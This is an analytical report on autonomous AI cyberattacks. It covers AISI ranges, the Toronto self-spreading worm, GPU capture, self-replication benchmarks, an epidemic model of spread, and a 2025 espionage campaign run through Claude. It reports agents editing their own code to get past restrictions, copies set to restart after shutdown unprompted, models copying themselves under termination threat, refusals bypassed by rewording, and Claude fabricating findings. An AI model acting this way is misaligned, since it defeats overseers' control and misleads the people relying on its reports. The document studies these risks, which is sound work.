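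The most important difference is that nobody in these ranges is trying to stop the attack. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated protection on its hosts, but no security team to investigate its warnings. A team would have had more than 15 hours to notice a typical attack by GPT-6.2 Astra, but the fastest attack was short enough to start after the staff went home and finish before they came back.

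The risk of discovery compounds just as errors do. If each action has a 2% chance of leading a defender to remove the agent, the agent has only a 52% chance of getting through 32 actions. Retries increase the risk. An agent that succeeds at 80% of its attempts, and tries up to three times per step, makes about 40 attempts over 32 steps, which lowers its chance of avoiding removal to about 45%. The actual reduction is likely to be larger, because a failed login or a crashed service is probably more conspicuous than a successful step.

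Newer models are not clearly better at avoiding detection. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51%, although Astra did better than Sol in every other category. AISI's ranges would not reveal this weakness because they don't reward agents for going undetected.

A few tests have added a defence that responds to the attack. Alias Robotics, a security company, ran AI attackers in cyber ranges where an automated defender closed ports and altered rules during the attack. Its blog post *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that this cut the attackers' success rate to between 0% and 55%, and prevented every attack in several configurations. The team's research, however, gives 0–55% as the size of the reduction, which would mean that the defender made no difference in some configurations. The company sells this kind of defence, so the more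 favourable version needs better support than a blog post. Either way, the effect evidently varied widely between networks.

AISI has also tested models on the test copy of its own cloud environment, which has exactly the same detection systems as the live one. AISI reports that all the models found weaknesses worth fixing. Finding weaknesses is a smaller task than completing an attack, but AISI uses this system in its own work and did not build it for the models to break into.

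Real attackers seldom face anything as well defended as Zero Energy. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and none of them used a new kind of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributes the rise largely to freely available hacking harnesses combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The Last Ones is the more relevant range for a company with old software and reused passwords, and anybody can already download one of the models that can finish it.

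## The Toronto experiment with a self-spreading agent

On 2 June 2026, researchers led by Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto published an experiment in which an agent spread by copying itself, which none of the agents in AISI's ranges had to do. It broke into hosts, used what it found there to enter others, and installed working copies of itself, with no human help after launch. U of T Engineering News' *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* describes the team as the first to power such an adaptive worm with AI models that anyone can download.

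Guan and colleagues call a self-spreading AI attacker "a present capability". Their results support this for an unguarded network of weak machines, with computing power supplied from outside. Most outside experts who commented accept that much, but several doubt that the agent would do nearly as well on a real company's network.

### The network and the agent

The researchers built an imaginary company, FakeCorp, out of 33 virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Twenty were Linux servers and workstations, four ran Windows, and five represented Linux machines with a powerful GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The other four imitated small devices: a printer, a camera, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor. The network was not segmented, so every machine could reach every other.

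The researchers planted at least one weakness in each host, chosen from standard lists of flaws and techniques that real attackers use. Some were catalogued flaws, such as the one EternalBlue exploits. Others were general security mistakes, including factory passwords and, as at the invented company, a maintenance job that any account could alter.

The agent began on one machine inside the network, with no information about the layout, operating systems or weaknesses. Guan and colleagues call this a "zero-knowledge" start, which is slightly too strong because their inventory lists login details "provided" to the agent as the way into at least two of the hosts.

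The agent used an open-weight model released in 2025, compressed to fit on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The researchers have not named the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it was unusually good for its size, or how much better this year's small models would do.

The harness divided each attack into eight phases, from finding hosts to launching a copy of the agent. In each phase, it called the model several times for every action and gave each call a narrow job, such as drafting a plan, removing ideas that had already failed, or judging whether the attack was making progress. The public version of the paper leaves out the agent's tools and much of the harness to keep criminals from using it as a blueprint.

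The paper gives no figures for the same model without this harness, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the harness contributed to the agent's success. CSO Online's *AI worm prototype shows attackers don’t need Mythos* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It cites a study from earlier that year by the security firm Forescout, which found that models small enough for a single GPU were still poor at finding and exploiting flaws.

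The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. They counted a host as taken only if the agent gained administrator control, although a copy of the agent can often run without it. A criminal's worm could skip that step on some hosts and so might spread further.

The agent could alter its own records, so the researchers also inspected every host independently. Deciding whether the agent had identified the right weakness took more judgement, because it described weaknesses in its own words. The researchers used another language model to decide this and to classify the reasons for failure. The counts of hosts taken over are therefore more reliable than the percentages for identification and causes of failure.

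### Results after a week

| Stage | Success rate | Average hosts per run, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the weakness | 82% of attempts | 31.3 |
| Gaining administrator control | 44% of attempts | 23.1 |
| Launching a working copy | 88% of hosts taken | 20.4 |

CSO Online interprets the 44% as the agent's success rate only in attempts where it had already identified the weakness. If so, the agent gained control in about 36% of all attempts (0.82 × 0.44), close to the 34% calculated from the paper's counts for individual hosts.

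An average run had about 66 attempts. If 82% of them identified the weakness, 44% of those gained control and 88% of those produced a copy, a run would end with about 21 copies, close to the 20.4 the researchers counted. The worm spread through most of the network even though roughly two in three attempts failed.

The worm exploited 70% of the network's 33 hosts. The study's best-known figure, 73.8%, is presented as a share of the network but counts only the 31.3 hosts whose weakness the agent had identified. The paper's figure for copying, 61.8%, is a share of all 33 hosts.

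Goldman's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026) reported the result as nearly three-quarters of the machines on the network. The Hacker News' *Researchers build self replicating AI* (2026) more accurately described it as a share of the hosts that the worm actively targeted. CSO Online reported that the worm spread to 27 of the 33 hosts, but that figure came from a single run that the researchers had picked as an illustration.

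The 70% figure may slightly understate the agent's ability, because a setup mistake made one of the GPU hosts impossible to exploit in 10 of the 15 runs.

Copies of the agent made further copies, and the longest chain in each run averaged about five generations. Two runs reached seven. The prompt worms that spread by direct message weakened as each assistant reworded the text. A program is copied without rewording, so distance from the original agent matters much less.

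Reusing findings also worked, though less reliably. Getting into each of five hosts required a password used elsewhere on the network. Three of them also required the agent to exploit a software flaw to gain administrator control. The other two required only the password, and the agents took one in 11 of 38 attempts and the other in 9 of 40. Many of the failures probably came before any copy had found the password, when an agent could not have succeeded however good its model was.

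### Where the attempts failed

In about 18% of attempts, the agent never identified the weakness. Sometimes it identified flaws the host didn't have. At other times it focused on an ordinary login service or web server and missed the vulnerable program next to it. Its identification rate was lowest for websites, at 73.5%, and highest for flaws that let a user with limited access become an administrator, at 94.1%.

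The agent identified catalogued flaws (80.3%) and general weaknesses (82.6%) at similar rates. An agent can often find a catalogued flaw by looking up a version number, but it has to recognise a general weakness, such as a careless setting, from several clues. The similar rates are some of the best evidence in the study that the agent did more than match software to a list.

Getting an attack to work was harder. Technical errors, such as misplaced quotation marks, wrong tool settings and not using one step's result in the next, caused 66% of the failures at this stage. In another 25%, the agent identified the kind of weakness but couldn't find the particular page, field or service that had it.

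Lin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about ARTEMIS, which they thought was limited more by its ability to recognise weaknesses than by its ability to exploit them. The two findings can both be right, because ARTEMIS ran on much stronger models, which write better code, and it had to search a live network where most machines may have had no serious weaknesses. On FakeCorp, every host was vulnerable.

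Success also depended on the kind of target. Once it had identified the weakness, the agent succeeded 72% of the time with flaws that turn limited access into administrator control and 63% of the time with flaws in network services. For websites, Windows machines and the two hosts that required only a password, the rates were between 34% and 49%. Guan and colleagues suggest that the difference arises partly because public hacking exercises, which developers use to test and improve agents, mostly involve Linux services. The agent also had to work out a website's structure from its replies, and it often invented pages that didn't exist. Much of what a model has read about Windows administration is written for people who click through menus.

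The agent did about as well without Metasploit's ready-made exploits as with them. In the Fudan test, however, many attacks failed because Metasploit had no suitable exploit. The Toronto harness had its own library of techniques and documented flaws, which may explain the difference.

The agents took all 33 hosts at least once across the 15 runs, but they rarely succeeded on some of them. They succeeded in only 1 of 54 attempts on the host with the web flaw that intruders used against Equifax in 2017, and in 8 of 30 attempts on the host open to EternalBlue. WannaCry would probably have taken the EternalBlue host within minutes and then stopped, since none of the others had the flaw it needed. The agents were much less reliable than WannaCry at exploiting that flaw, but they still took most of the network.

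Guan and colleagues attribute these failures to the limits of their small model and expect better models to reduce them. That seems likely for misplaced quotation marks and wrong settings, because stronger coding models make fewer such errors. It is less clear for the hosts that required a password, because a better model would still have to wait for one.

#### The flaws from April and May 2026

The agent succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts (61%) on the three hosts with flaws newer than the model's training, well above its average for all hosts. It had instructions for these flaws, and two of the flaws were of the kind it was best at exploiting.

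The agent read documents from a collection that the researchers had prepared. Press reports made it sound more independent than that. Goldman writes that the worm could read fresh security notices online in real time. The researchers also write that the worm can use new flaws "within hours of disclosure". Adding a document to the collection could well take only hours, but the flaws in the test had been public for up to several weeks.

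### How much of the copying was prepared

To copy itself, the agent had to transfer its software to the new host, install everything the software depends on, and start it. The model was bad at this and kept making errors when it set up the software on very basic machines or needed a component it couldn't download.

The researchers therefore wrote special copying tools that handle most of the routine steps. The model deals with unexpected problems, such as a denied permission or a missing component. With these tools, the agents got a copy running on 88% of the hosts they took over.

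In this respect the worm resembles older ones, whose programmers also worked out the copying in advance. During the attack, the model mainly works out how to break in, and it makes repairs when the installation goes wrong. This doesn't weaken the case that such a worm is possible, because a criminal would presumably prepare the same tools. But the 88% reflects the researchers' engineering more than the model's ability to reproduce itself unaided.

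The agent also did things that nobody had planned. Several times it changed its own code to get past restrictions that the researchers had put within its reach. In two runs it set up its copies to restart if somebody shut them down, although nobody had instructed it to. It never got out of the test network, because the containment controls ran outside the virtual machines. These cases are anecdotal, and the researchers give no rate for them, but they suggest that shutting down a copy may not be enough to remove it, even if nobody designed the worm to survive a shutdown.

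### Where the computing power came from

The study's most ambitious claim is that the worm can run on its victims' computing power. When it takes over a host with a suitable GPU, it installs its model there, and copies on weaker machines send their queries to that host. The attacker then pays nothing for each extra victim, and defenders have no central server to shut down.

In the main runs, however, the agents shared a pool of 30 GPUs, which was all Guan and colleagues had and too few to equip every GPU host in 15 simultaneous runs. When an agent took over one of the five GPU hosts, it launched a copy as usual, but the copy did not run its own model. Each copy sent its requests back through the chain of infected machines to the starting machine, which forwarded them to the pool.

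Disconnecting the starting machine would therefore have cut every copy off from its model. The paper justifies the arrangement by assuming that the worm had captured GPUs elsewhere before it reached FakeCorp. That may be reasonable for a worm that has been spreading for weeks, but the attacker would have to provide the first GPU for a new one.

The researchers tested the missing step separately by giving the agent administrator passwords for the five GPU hosts, this time with real GPUs attached. The agent had to install the model, get it running and launch a copy that used it. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). In 30 of the same 32 attempts, it made an ordinary copy without its own model. Most of the difference came from the extra software that a model needs.

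A rough calculation suggests that the worm could have captured enough GPUs to replace the pool. Judging by the counts for individual hosts, the agents took over about four of the five GPU hosts in a typical run. If they had installed the model on 69% of those, the worm would have finished the week with about three working GPUs, compared with the equivalent of two that the pool gave each run.

The main difference is that the runs had their computing power from the first minute, while a real worm would have to capture it host by host. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their times may be optimistic for this reason. They also did not try a full week on captured GPUs alone, so the self-sustaining worm in the paper's abstract is a plausible inference from two experiments.

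Even with the pool, the worm was slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because the agent queried its model hundreds of times for each target. It also spread at a fairly steady rate at first, whereas a worm normally speeds up as each new copy joins the attack. This may be because the pool was fixed, so more copies had to share the same two GPUs' worth of computing power. The worm slowed later as it ran short of easy hosts.

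In this design, an infected camera gives the worm another position on the network and forwards the worm's queries to a machine with a GPU. The camera can't do any reasoning itself, so Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology overstates its role when he says in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that it becomes "a thinking node in the attack network". The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, correctly reports that the worm can attack small devices but can't operate without a more powerful machine somewhere.

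Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told Goldman that an agent carrying its own model gives defenders an advantage, because the files are very large and moving them creates unusual traffic that a security team could notice. He expects this advantage to shrink as models get smaller.

The need for a GPU may also shrink because one model can run split across several cheap devices, such as smart TV boxes, as Anthropic showed in October 2026. In *Hackers’ new weapon could soon hide in your smart home*, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports that Papernot singled this out as the new part of the company's work. His own team's worm needed a GPU that few homes or small offices own.

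The agent used a downloaded model, so no AI company could have refused its requests or closed its account, whether or not it ran on captured GPUs. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, had this in mind when he called the result "bigger than Mythos" in Goldman's article. Anthropic could restrict access to Mythos, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

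### No secure hosts and no defenders

Every host on FakeCorp was vulnerable, and none had antivirus software, an active firewall or any program that looks for attacks. The hosts kept ordinary logs, but nobody acted on them. Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University called FakeCorp "a target-rich test environment" in Live Science. He thinks the study shows that the approach is possible, but not that it would work reliably against a company with even minimal defences.

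Guan and colleagues list the same limitations. They wanted to study how the agent reasons and adapts, so they removed things that would have obscured this, and they argue that the limitations don't affect the kind of threat they identified. Their argument is a good answer to the claim that such a worm can't exist, but it doesn't show how far one would spread.

Secure hosts would reduce the number of targets and also waste the worm's time. On FakeCorp, an agent could abandon a wrong theory about a host and eventually find the real weakness. A secure host has no weakness to find, and this agent often inferred flaws that didn't exist, so it could go from one wrong theory to another. The harness limits how long the agent can work on one host, but its copies would return later, as they did with the hard hosts on FakeCorp. The experiment can't show how much time the worm would waste this way, because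 none of the hosts was secure.

The agent was also easy to notice. An average run included about 44 failed attempts to take over a host, as well as the scanning and repeated logins. "Even a basic monitoring setup could flag some of that behavior", Agee said. In comments to the New York Times quoted by The Star, Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, called AI systems "unpredictable and clumsy" and said their odd behaviour can set off defences.

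The researchers don't dispute this. They deliberately gave the agent no instructions or tools for hiding, partly to avoid helping criminals, and they report that it left consistent traces that a monitoring system could look for. They reply that a future attacker could use the same reasoning ability to avoid detection. That is possible, but the study has no results on it, and in Irregular's tests GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, succeeded at only about half of its evasion tasks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* fairly calls the study stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation.

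Papernot's public statements have varied on how much ordinary defences would help. When the study came out, he told the New York Times that stopping such a worm requires "a perfectly secure system", which nobody can build at present. In the team's answers to common questions, however, Guan and colleagues describe their undivided network as a worst case and expect even basic segmentation to limit the worm substantially. By September, Papernot was arguing in *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* (Pinto, 2026) that AI mostly exposes how weak existing security already is, and that investing in basics such as stronger authentication would be easier than hoping for a sophisticated AI defence. The experiment gives more support to the later view, because the agent failed in two out of three attempts even against unguarded machines, so a defence wouldn't have to be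 perfect to stop it.

### Patches, cheap targets and the skill required

Papernot also said that no single software fix can protect devices from the worm. The results support this, because the agents exploited dozens of different weaknesses and patching any one would have protected only one or two hosts.

Vazdar went further in Live Science, saying, "Patch one hole, and it finds another." The researchers did not test this. They never repaired a host during a run to see whether the agent would find another way in, and their inventory lists only one intended route into each host. When the agent gave up on a host, it usually moved to another machine. So patching a machine still protects it, unless it has another weakness, but this may be of little help to a company with hundreds of neglected machines.

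The university's headline was that the worm "could target any online device". Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University called this kind of claim "technically correct and emotionally misleading", because any device with vulnerable software has always been open to malicious code.

Attackers have tended to ignore printers and cameras because breaking in took more effort than the device was worth. The researchers argue that if each extra break-in takes almost no effort, a camera is worth taking over just as a route to a better target. FakeCorp's small devices were easy targets. Across the 15 runs, the agents took over the printer 14 times, the gateway and the sensor 13 times each, and the camera 10 times. Together, that is 83% of the possible total, compared with 70% for the network as a whole. The researchers had planted the weaknesses, so these figures can't show how many real cameras have similar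 ones.

David Lie, another professor at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American (*Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*) that the work is a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly. Lie commented on the manuscript but wasn't part of the team. He also pointed out that the same ability to find weaknesses can help people fix them.

Nobody has to pay for a leading AI model to build a worm like this, but it still takes skill, as U of T Engineering News acknowledges. The Toronto team spent much of its effort making up for a weak model, with tools for tasks the model couldn't do and checks that kept it from repeating mistakes. That work may become less necessary. Gadi Evron, co-creator of an open-source harness for security research, told CSO Online that new models can often do with a single prompt what their predecessors needed a harness to do.

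## Computing power and speed of spread

Unlike older worms, an attack agent needs a running model. The Slammer worm of 2003 was only 376 bytes long and ran entirely on each machine it infected. The Toronto agent queried its model hundreds of times for each target, so computing power limited both where it could operate and how fast it spread.

### Bought, rented and captured computing power

An attacker can pay an AI company for access to its model, or run an open-weight model on a rented machine with a GPU or on a GPU that the agent has captured. The rental prices in the table come from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

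| Source | Price | Models available | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial AI service | Per token, for example $85 for one full attempt at The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6 | The strongest, with safety filters | The AI company, for every copy on the account at once |
| Rented GPUs | $1–2 an hour for one A100, $5–8 for two H100s | Any open-weight model that fits | The rental company, or a victim that blocks the machine's address |
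| Captured GPUs | No rent | Any open-weight model that fits | The owner of each machine, separately |

A worm that relied on one commercial AI account would be easy to stop, because closing the account would leave every copy without a model. Stolen accounts would make this harder. Guan and colleagues kept their agent from using any AI account keys it might find on infected machines, but they warn that a future worm could use such keys, along with the victims' cloud computers. The AI company could still cancel each key, but only after someone noticed the theft.

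Copies of an agent that rely on a rented machine for computing power have to contact that machine, so a victim can disable the copies on its own network by blocking the machine's address.

The hardware a worm captures has no single owner. In the Toronto design, copies switch to another GPU host when theirs is overloaded or goes offline. The worm can't survive the loss of every GPU host, so Guan and colleagues are wrong to write that it would survive the loss of any subset of infected hosts. On FakeCorp, five of the 33 machines had GPUs. Removing those five would leave the copies on the printer and the camera with no GPU host to query, unless the worm also held GPUs on another network.

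### How much memory a model needs

A model's parameters, the numbers its developer set in training, normally have to fit in the GPU's memory. Two bytes per parameter is a common format. People can compress a model to one byte or half a byte per parameter, usually with some loss of quality. Multiplying gives the minimum memory in gigabytes:

| Parameters | Two bytes each | One byte each | Half a byte each |
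|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 27 billion | 54 | 27 | 14 |
| 122 billion | 244 | 122 | 61 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

Air and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on one 80 GB A100. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needed two 80 GB H100s because its weights took up about 119 GB, or roughly one byte per parameter. It uses only about 10 billion parameters for each token, which makes it faster, but all 122 billion must be in memory. Kimi K2 Thinking, the strongest open-weight model in the Fudan test of 300 servers, has about a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need seven 80 GB GPUs.

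A model also needs working memory for every request it is handling. In the Toronto experiment, a GPU with 96 GB could handle about six requests at once, but one with 80 GB could handle only about three.

Air and colleagues write that the 27-billion-parameter model "runs on consumer-grade hardware", based on a size threshold from Epoch AI. They ran it only on the A100, a data-centre chip. A compressed version would fit in the 32 GB of memory on a top gaming card, but they didn't test whether that version would hack and copy itself as well as the original.

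Much smaller models might fit inside the malware itself. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters on two jobs malware does after a break-in: listing a machine's files and writing code for a hidden way back in. Given an algorithm to follow and some worked examples, the largest model almost always produced working code within five tries. But the researchers chose the jobs, and no model had to do the breaking in, where the Toronto agent did most of its reasoning. Hortea and colleagues consider even these models too demanding for widespread use in malware at present.

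### How common suitable GPUs are

Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years, most of them with at least 80 GB of memory. They started from Nvidia's data-centre revenue of about $472 billion and typical prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives 12 to 19 million, a little below their estimate, and some of the revenue came from networking equipment, which would lower the result further.

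The number of chips sold is a poor guide to how many company networks have one, because a single data centre can hold tens of thousands, while a business like the invented online shop has no reason to buy a $30,000 chip. On FakeCorp, the researchers chose to have 15% of the hosts represent machines with a suitable GPU. Neither group measured the share in ordinary networks. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, and they expect finding ones that an agent can reach and exploit to be the main obstacle to self-copying outside the laboratory.

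In a network with no such GPU, every copy has to use a model running outside the network, and the company can block that traffic. If the worm split its model across several cheap devices, they would have to exchange data for every token, which would probably make the agent slow.

### Whether each new infection is free

Guan and colleagues write that "the attacker's marginal cost per new infection is zero" because their worm can run on stolen computing power. Victims pay for the hardware and electricity, as they did with WannaCry. But the main experiment didn't test the zero-cost claim, because the researchers supplied the GPUs.

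Each run in their experiment had the equivalent of two GPUs for seven days, or 336 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $336–672 to rent at $1–2 an hour. That is about $16–33 for each of the 20.4 working copies in an average run. This expense would be negligible for an attacker seeking a customer database but significant for one trying to compromise a million cameras, for whom free computing power would change which machines were worth attacking.

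Captured computing power is also limited. An infected camera adds no GPU, so the copy running on it joins the other agents waiting for the same model, which slows the attacker down. A criminal who uses a captured GPU to attack printers also gives up the income from mining cryptocurrency on it or selling access to it. Each new infection gives defenders another chance to notice the worm. These drawbacks are very small for any one infection, but a sensible attacker would still take them into account.

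### Tests of self-copying

Capturing a GPU host helps a worm only if the agent can install its model there. The Toronto agent usually did so when it had administrator passwords. Other tests of self-copying gave models other kinds of help.

RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, splits self-replication into obtaining computing resources, acquiring the model's weights, installing them on new machines and staying in operation. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks. A model could meet that standard by succeeding in only 7% of independent tries. RepliBench also scores each task separately, so no model had to complete the whole sequence or recover from its own earlier mistakes.

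In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested the whole sequence on 32 open-weight models. Eleven copied themselves at least once in ten tries. The best two, Qwen2.5-32B and a version of Mistral Large, succeeded seven times, and a Qwen model with only 14 billion parameters succeeded three times.

The Fudan University researchers explicitly told each agent to replicate itself. They gave it login details for a service that set up the target, an isolated environment with an 80 GB GPU. The agent's files included scripts for starting the model, but it still had to work out the order of the steps and find some software that the researchers had deliberately left off the list of components. The test shows that these models could install themselves on a prepared machine they had permission to use, but they did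 not have to break in.

Air and colleagues, of the security lab Palisade Research, also required the agent to break into the target machine. They gave it the target's address, but it had to find the one simple flaw in the target's web application. Exploiting that flaw exposed login details for the whole machine. The target had a suitable GPU and no defences.

Qwen3.6-27B broke in and made a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 runs (33%), and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did so in 9 of 47 (19%). Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%), but it installed the larger Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, although rewording the request sometimes got it to comply.

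A year earlier, Claude Opus 4 had succeeded in only 6% of runs. The improvement since then came after the break-in, in transferring the weights and getting the model to run. Opus 4 had already gained administrator control of this target in all 36 of its runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of 36. The researchers link the rise to better hacking and coding, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, but the break-in success rate on this target had no room to improve.

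In another demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had provided a GPU at every stop and set up the machines so that the agent's original instructions led it from one to the next.

The self-replication tests in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* are simplified too. Air and colleagues cite a rise in success rates on these tests from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and add that AISI saw no model try to copy itself unprompted. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), however, reports that more than half of the 21 models tested were prone to uncontrolled copying under pressures such as a threat of termination. This tendency hardly matters for a criminal's worm, because the criminal can tell the agent to copy itself.

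### A simple epidemic model

A standard model of contagious disease gives a rough idea of how quickly defenders have to remove infected hosts to stop a worm:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

Here t is time in days, I is the number of infected hosts, and dI/dt is the rate at which that number changes. N is the number of hosts the worm could infect. The infection rate β (beta) is the number of hosts that one infected host would infect per day if all the others were still uninfected. The factor 1 − I/N lowers this rate as uninfected hosts run out. Defenders clean infected hosts at the removal rate γ (gamma), so a host stays infected for 1/γ days on average. In the model, the worm can infect a cleaned host again, as it could if staff wiped the machine without fixing the weakness.

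The Toronto agent took about five days to reach half of FakeCorp's 33 hosts, and nobody removed any copies, so γ was zero. Starting from one infected host, the equation's solution is I = 33/(1 + 32e^(−βt)). The number of infected hosts reaches half of 33 when βt = ln 32, which gives β = ln 32 / 5, or about 0.69 a day. At that rate, infections at first double once a day.

The reproduction number is the average number of hosts that one infected host infects before defenders remove it. Early in an outbreak it equals β/γ, where β is the rate at which an infected host infects others and γ is the rate at which defenders remove infected hosts. The infection tends to grow if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If only 30% of hosts are vulnerable, 70% of a copy's attempts fail, and the reproduction number is 30% of what it would be if every host were vulnerable.

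| Average time before removal | Reproduction number, all hosts vulnerable | Reproduction number, 30% vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 days | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 days | 6.9 | 2.1 |

The ten-day row is plausible. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 Mandiant report in which organisations took a median of ten days just to detect an intrusion. With a delay that long, the worm would spread even if most hosts were secure.

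An outbreak can spread even when the reproduction number is below 1. At 0.7, an outbreak that starts with one host infects about three on average, including the first. At 2.1, an outbreak still has a 48% chance of dying out early, because defenders may happen to remove the first few copies before they spread. If it survives, the number of infected hosts levels off at about 17 of the 33, where new infections balance removals.

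The equation fits the Toronto results only roughly. It predicts about 4 infected hosts after two days, 7 after three days and 26 after a week. Guan and colleagues found that growth was linear at first. A straight line from one host to half the network in five days gives 7 hosts after two days and 10 after three. By the end of the week the agents had taken 23 hosts and had working copies on 20.

The mismatch matters most at the start of an outbreak. If growth follows the straight line, the worm takes about three hosts on its first day, when it has very few copies, so removing hosts after a day might be too slow to contain it, despite the 0.7 in the table. Later copies each took far fewer hosts, as the easy hosts ran out and more copies shared a pool that could handle only about ten requests at once for each run.

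The 30% column is also based on the assumption that a copy spends as long on a secure host as on a vulnerable one. An agent that quickly gave up on secure hosts would spread faster than the table shows, and one that kept pursuing nonexistent flaws in them would spread more slowly.

### Slammer, Witty and faster inference

Between 1998 and 2005, according to Halstead and Righetti, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Slammer appeared in January 2003 and attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched six months earlier. David Moore and colleagues measured the outbreak and found that infections at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in total. It was small enough to fit in a single packet, so an infected machine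 could send it to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. The fitted Toronto worm doubles once a day, about 10,000 times slower than Slammer's initial rate.

In March 2004, the Witty worm infected about 12,000 machines in half an hour and overwrote parts of their hard disks. It exploited a flaw in firewalls and other security products made by Internet Security Systems, so its victims had taken some trouble over security. They had very little time to install a patch, because Witty appeared only a day after the flaw was announced.

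Staff can't remove infected machines fast enough to keep up with such a worm. Slammer's reproduction number would have started at about 290 even if staff had cleaned infected hosts after an average of one hour. They would have more time against the Toronto worm. At the fitted rate, with every host vulnerable, its reproduction number stays below 1 if hosts stay infected for less than about 35 hours on average.

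Guan and colleagues expect this window to shrink as inference (running the model) gets faster. If the whole attack ran ten times as fast, infections would double every 2.4 hours and the 35 hours would become 3.5. Faster inference would also let one captured GPU serve more copies, which would help a worm most where GPUs are scarce.

But an agent also spends time on scans, logins and installing software, which a faster model doesn't shorten. If these steps take up a tenth of the total time, inference that is ten times faster would speed up the worm only about fivefold, and no improvement in inference could make it more than ten times as fast. Copying the model adds another delay. Sending 119 GB, about 300 million times the size of Slammer, takes at least 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. Air and colleagues report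 30 to 60 minutes for each complete copy.

Palisade's agents were already much faster than Toronto's. The Decoder reports that in a simulator the lab built from its test results, the agents made 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit, since the simulator assumes an endless supply of targets as weak as those in the test. Most of the difference from Toronto's one doubling a day probably comes from Palisade's easier targets and the GPU available on each.

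An agent could avoid most of these delays if it found a flaw that many machines share. It could then write an ordinary worm to exploit that flaw, which would spread at the speed of fixed code and need no model. A single patch would stop the worm, and only the slower agent could attack patched machines.

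## Intrusions carried out by AI agents

Since 2025, AI agents have broken into companies and government bodies with widely varying amounts of human direction. Some attackers approved every major step, while others picked the targets and left the agents to work. In July 2026, agents broke into a company that no person had told them to attack. Most accounts of these intrusions come from the AI companies whose models were involved, from victims, or from security firms that sell protection, and each source saw only part of what happened.

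### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. The company confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation, closing the group's accounts as it found them.

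The group's operators chose each target and built a harness that divided the work among several instances of Claude. They told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and tried stolen credentials on one internal system after another. It sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service and kept notes that let another operator take over. Nearly all the hacking tools were ordinary open-source software.

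Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. They approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack.

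The 80–90% figure therefore measures Claude's share of the work, which is weak evidence of how much control it had. Claude never chose a target, though it chose most of the next steps and much of the method. An operator could have stopped the attack by withholding approval, however much of the work Claude had already done.

Claude also made mistakes that the operators had to catch. According to Anthropic, it "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting publicly available information as a secret discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS also reported logins that had never happened, so the weakness isn't limited to one harness.

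The report names no victims and gives no technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. It also doesn't explain how Anthropic arrived at its 80–90% estimate. In the two examples with timings, the operators accounted for only about 3–5% of the combined time, so the estimate must count something else, perhaps building the harness.

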